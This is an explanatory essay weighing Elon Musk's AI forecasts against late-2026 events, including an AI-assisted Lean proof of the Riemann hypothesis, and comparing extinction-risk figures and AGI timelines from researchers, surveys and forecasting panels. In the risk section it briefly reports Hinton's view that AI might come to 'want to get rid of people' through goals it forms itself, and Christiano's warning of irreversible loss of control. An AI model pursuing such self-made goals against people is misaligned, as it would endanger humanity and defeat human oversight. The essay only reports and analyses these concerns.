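On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed it over about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed it the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that two classes of algebraic problem,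 VP and VNP, are different, which had been an open question since 1979, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates says he thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours".

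But AI is still unreliable. Marcus wrote in September that machines struggled with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. Writing a proof in Lean avoids this problem because its checker rejects any step that does not follow, but most work has no such check.

People also still choose the problems and often suggest how to solve them. In November Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a step towards describing the known elementary particles and forces on a grid of separate points, which physicists have struggled to do for decades. VentureBeat reports that Craig supplied the strategy and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra led the detailed work on the proof. Choosing good questions is a large part of the best scientists' work, and these results do not show that AI does it better than they do.

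If "smarter than any human" means better at every intellectual task, the Davos forecast will almost certainly fail on 31 December. But people don't usually use "smarter" that strictly. Someone who proved the Riemann hypothesis could claim to be the smartest person alive even if they were very bad at reading clocks. Judged by its best work, AI may already have surpassed any single human in mathematics, and Musk could reasonably say that he was right. His case is weaker because he said "any human" rather than "any mathematician", and because people still guided the best of this work.

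Two of his earlier deadlines also ran out this autumn. The Riyadh forecast, that AI would be able to do anything a person can, expired on 29 October 2026 at the latest. If it includes physical work, it was plainly wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot now in use comes close to even 1 percent of a person's productivity. If it covers only work done at a computer, it was much closer, but still wrong because AI was less reliable than a careful person.

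Another of Musk's deadlines came a month later. In November 2023 he had said at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* conference, that AI was less than three years from being able to write a novel as good as one by J.K. Rowling, discover new physics or invent new technology. This forecast is better than most of his because it gives examples. It comes closest to being right on physics. Craig's result is new, though he calls it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, has also used GPT-6 Astra to propose a quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists dispute. The forecast is harder to defend on the novel, and Marcus wrote in September that prize-worthy fiction was still beyond AI. Musk was roughly right if any one of the examples is enough, but not if he meant all of them.

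### The declaration of November 2026

On 22 November, two days after Alpöge released his proof, Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The singularity is a supposed point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast to predict. Investment Watch Blog embeds the post. Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a science broadcaster and former professional poker player, according to an article that the forum user srmanuel (2026) reposted in *Welcome to the Singularity*.

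Two months earlier Musk had told Chollet that AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. If he meant superintelligence in the usual sense, he had just brought his forecast forward by at least a year.

He may have had good reason to change his mind, since a forecaster should do so when something as important as this proof comes nine years early. The proof surprised almost everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected it in 2035.

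But Musk was also using an easier definition. ifeng's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026) reports in Chinese that, in another post that day, he called the proof "another" stunning achievement of superintelligence, which implies that superintelligence had arrived even earlier. EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports that he said a proof would meet his definition because it would show AI doing something beyond current human ability, though the article wrongly calls the problem unsolved, so it is not the most reliable source. Taken literally, this definition is far too easy to meet, since chess computers have played beyond human ability for decades. A sensible version would require AI to solve a problem that the best human minds had failed to solve. Claude has done that, but it is not the same as surpassing people in every field, so the November declaration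 doesn't show that the September forecast has come true early.

Yudkowsky says that people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. So Musk did not make up this test after the event, but he had not tied any of his dated forecasts to it.

"Singularity" is even harder to define. In February 2026 Musk had already called a social network where AI agents talk to one another the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). On the day he replied to Boeree, he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. A term that covers a social network, a software update and a famous mathematical proof is too broad to use for checking a forecast.

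Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, was a little more careful that day, writing that superintelligence "is arriving" but that the remaining obstacles were no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. If he is right, a system could be clever enough for almost any job and still be unable to do many of them, which would help explain why Musk's broadest forecasts keep failing while AI's best results keep improving.

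### Wrong, or only early?

Marcus thinks Musk is repeating himself. Comparing Musk's August 2026 forecast with his April 2024 forecast, Marcus wrote that all Musk had done was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027". Musk never answered Marcus's offers of a million-dollar bet, but that proves little, because Musk was briefly worth more than a trillion dollars in 2026. A million was about a millionth of his fortune and hardly worth negotiating over.

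Marcus is right that Musk moved the date without drawing attention to it. He is less convincing about AI itself. In September he wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he set at the end of 2024. One was to turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Less than three months later, Claude had written 17 million lines of checkable proof for a theorem that nobody had proved before. His complaint that AI still makes things up has held up better.

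The best defence of Musk is that he predicted dates that were too early but was right about the direction. In April 2024, someone could have taken him to mean that AI would soon do the hardest intellectual work there is. That person would have been surprised by the delay, but much better prepared for November 2026 than someone who trusted the forecasters expecting a Riemann proof in 2035, because Musk was off by one or two years and those forecasters were off by nine.

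This defence works better for mathematics than for his forecasts as a whole. He predicted AI that could do anything, but it has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The defence also credits him with expecting AI to improve, as almost everyone in the field did. Musk differed from them in how soon he expected AI to surpass people at everything, and so far he has been wrong each time the date has come.

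## How his figures compare with other forecasters'

Two forecasts of disaster are comparable only if they describe the same event, over the same period, under the same conditions. News reports usually compare only the percentages, so Musk can seem to agree with people who think the danger is several times smaller than he does.

The horizon makes a large difference. Suppose the risk is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of getting through n years safely is (1 − r)ⁿ, so:

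chance of disaster within n years = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Solving for r gives the yearly risk behind a headline figure:

| Horizon | Yearly risk if the total is 10% | Yearly risk if the total is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.35% | 0.74% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 years | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Hinton has put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 to 20 percent over 30 years, and Musk gave Cruz the same range over five to ten. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, Musk's yearly risk is three to six times as high as Hinton's. The real risk is unlikely to be constant, since AI has to become powerful before it can kill everyone, but the calculation shows how much the meaning of a percentage depends on the period it covers.

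In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their median estimate was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Musk expects rapid progress, so the 5 percent figure is the better comparison for his estimates.

### Estimates by individuals

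| Forecaster | Date | Event | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Probably ten years or less | About 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | The coming decades | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None | "Not zero" |
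| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | Spring 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | 99.999999% |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | By spring 2024 | AI takes over or destroys humanity | None | Under 0.01% |

Hinton is the closest match to Musk, and he is clear about which event he is forecasting. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view that AI might "want to get rid of people" because of intermediate goals it had worked out for itself, even if nobody meant any harm. His time horizon is less clear. In 2024 he put the chance at 10 percent over 20 years, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. In August 2026, Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reported Hinton's figure as 10 to 20 percent within three decades.

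A month later Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed a reasonable estimate and that 1 percent would be silly. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less, as 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) reports in Chinese. Ten percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, the bottom of the range Musk gave Cruz. So Hinton may have roughly tripled his estimate of the yearly risk while his headline figure stayed the same. But in October he again spoke of "the coming decades", so he may never have meant his figure to be converted into a yearly rate.

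He was responding in September to a warning from a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, a long-standing researcher on AI safety, also supported the warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano gives a short horizon but no number, while most of the estimates in the table give a number but no short horizon.

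Without a definition or a deadline, Amodei's 25 percent doesn't show whether he is more worried than Musk, though it looks more pessimistic than anything Musk has said since 2024. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" might include a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war. Royle glosses the future Amodei was talking about as "our existence", which turns the figure into an extinction estimate.

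Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI as a priority alongside nuclear war. She told Royle that the chance is "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing". Musk also said "not zero" in July, but he had given percentages for the previous two years.

The two extreme estimates are more than two years old, and both are hard to defend. Yampolskiy gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of survival. To justify that, he would need to be able to make 100 million equally difficult predictions and get only one wrong. LeCun is less certain, but one in 10,000 is still a very confident estimate about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

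Yampolskiy called Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent "a bit too conservative", because he thinks nobody will be able to control AI once it is advanced enough. He argued that uncontrollable superintelligence would be equally bad whoever built it, so building it before a competitor would achieve nothing, which also bears on Musk's reason for building AI.

### Why Hinton's agreement adds little

Musk's and Hinton's figures count as roughly one estimate, because when Musk first gave his range, he was repeating Hinton's estimate, or what he remembered of it. If they had reached the same figure separately, each would have had some reason to trust it more.

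In September 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, said that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions. Shaw (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*, reports that Huang called Hinton's number unscientific. Hinton answered in a *Guardian* interview, which 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) describes in Chinese. He said he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10 percent chance of rolling over, you wouldn't get in.

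Huang sells AI chips and has an obvious interest in keeping people calm, but he and Hinton nearly agree on whether the risk can be estimated. Hinton had told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. He gave the figure that Musk adopted as a way of telling people to take the risk seriously.

### Surveys, a tournament and a panel

A group's estimate is less likely than an individual's to depend on one person's temperament. The largest survey with published extinction estimates is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in October 2025, two years after they asked the questions. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered.

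Everyone was asked to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, on the assumption that machines better than people at every task will one day exist. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent and the mean was 9. Each person also got one of three more direct questions:

- 1,321 people estimated the chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 percent.
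- 661 people estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The median was 10 percent.
- 655 people estimated the chance that it would happen within 100 years. The median was 5 percent.

The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming that cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the median, the difference between the researchers' 5 or 10 percent and the bottom of Musk's range doesn't mean much. His 20 percent is clearly above the typical researcher's estimate, and a ten-year deadline would widen the gap, because most of these questions had no deadline and the third allowed a century.

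Only 15 percent of those contacted took part, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5 percent among people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, though it cannot show that the researchers are well informed about the risk.

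AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", and the following spring DismalScientist (2024), who runs a prediction market on them, was still waiting for them. A newer survey suggests that opinion has shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked which pace would make people most optimistic, 35 percent chose a slower one and 39 percent a faster one. The two surveys used different questions, and respondents were not asked for a probability in either case.

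The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, has tried harder to get considered answers. In 2022 it held a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. According to Hadshar and the institute, participants forecast and debated in four stages over four months, with rewards for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. One question was how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. Musk's 20 percent is about 50 times the superforecasters' figure, even though theirs covers a period almost eight times as long as the ten years he gave Cruz.

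The tournament ended around the time ChatGPT came out, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. FRI's current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions more than 300 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel forecast an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The experts' medians were:

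| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, a 5 percent chance by 2050 is about 0.2 percent a year, or 2 percent over ten years. Even over ten years, the longer of the two periods he gave Cruz, Musk is five to ten times as pessimistic as the median expert who accepts his view of how fast AI is moving. The true gap is wider because the experts' figure covers the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more likely than the death of everyone that Musk was estimating.

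The panel considers smaller disasters more likely. Its median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some panelists expected such events to frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened, which is one reason an expert might think AI is dangerous but give the largest catastrophes only a few percent chance.

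### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasters disagree even more about dates, partly because they define the milestone differently.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Better than humans "in almost everything" | 2027 |
| Sam Altman | September 2025 | Models that do things humans cannot | 2030 at the latest |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by 2030 |
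| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | 2025 | Human-level AI | 2031 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | AI that replaces a leading laboratory's programmers | 2027 or 2028 |
| FRI panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (median) |
| FRI panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Better and cheaper than humans at every task | 2047 (50% chance) |

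Amodei's date is the nearest to Musk's current one, the end of 2027 or 2028. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying only that he would be "very surprised" if models could not do things "that we ourselves cannot do" by then, which is a much weaker claim than the headline. Altman also said that he would call AI superintelligent once it made scientific discoveries that humans could not make alone, and that he expected this to be plausible in "another couple of years". The Riemann proof came 14 months later, with a mathematician guiding it.

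The AI Futures Project shows its working. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI and then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) he estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI once the speed-up reached 20 times. He assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, so:

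log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives spring 2028, counting from summer 2026. As a check, he and his colleagues compared actual events with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast. At 75 percent, the milestone would come in mid-2027.

These forecasters are well known for expecting AI soon, but their date is for the automation of programming. They expect AGI, which they define as AI that equals top experts at virtually every mental task, to come later. Musk expects AI to surpass people in every field at around the date they give for automated programming. Their forecasts also assume that no government slows the technology down, while he states no such condition.

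Musk's forecast contrasts most sharply with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He expects AI to meet his "anything digital" standard by the end of 2027, while the experts' median date for AGI is 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a publicly sold system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is close to Musk's and in some ways easier to meet, because the AI doesn't have to beat the best person.

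That date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 divided by 0.8). The conditional forecast is 50 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2065, so it reaches 62.5 percent around 2057. The question was also whether most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which might happen some time after it does. FRI has misreported a forecast with this kind of wording before. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would one day say progress had been rapid, but FRI's report presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. FRI corrected the report after a critic pointed this out, as *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

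There is some reason to think that the panel expects AI to progress too slowly. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete 80 percent of the time would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic.

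The AI Impacts date is older and depends heavily on how the survey asked for it. Half of the researchers named the year by which human-level AI would have a given probability, and their 50 percent point was 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for given years, which put the 50 percent point 34 years away. Another group forecast the automation of every occupation instead of every task, which should be nearly the same thing, and gave a 50 percent date of 2116. All of these questions included physical work, so none matches Musk's forecasts for digital work.

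Forecasters have moved toward Musk, though by very different amounts. The Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly in August 2026. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, FRI's experts raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 2040, but only by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Musk moved his own date later, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027 or 2028. The gap between him and Metaculus shrank from about 14 years to three or four, mostly because Metaculus moved. None of these groups had seen November's proofs when they made these forecasts.

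### Whether such probabilities mean anything

These comparisons assume that a figure like 10 percent is informative. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that such figures are not informative enough for governments to act on. They argue that a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as a car insurer does, but AI has never caused human extinction and no other event is similar enough to use instead. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones. No such theory exists for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

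After months of argument in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. These estimates differed by a factor of at least 100.

A good track record does not solve the problem, they say, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates small risks. A forecaster who knows the true probability of everything would score almost the same as one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and the second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by about 0.0000003. Because luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3, telling the two apart would take around a trillion forecasts.

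That number comes from an example in which the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than most people ever answer, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to AI.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones, and that numbers show how opinion changes as evidence comes in. Her example is Metaculus's question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor,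 because Russia had invaded Ukraine before and the question was settled within weeks.

Her better argument is that their own conclusion, that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no past cases or theory behind it. Grace makes the general point in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that rushing or regulating a technology means betting on a guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guess down. A government that ignores a 10 percent estimate because it is unreliable is acting as though the figure were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for that.

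Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no policy should depend on the risk being 10 percent rather than 1 percent. They prefer policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean, which is hard to answer without numbers. But numbers are a poor way to raise an alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she headed the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15 percent and offered it as a sign of optimism.
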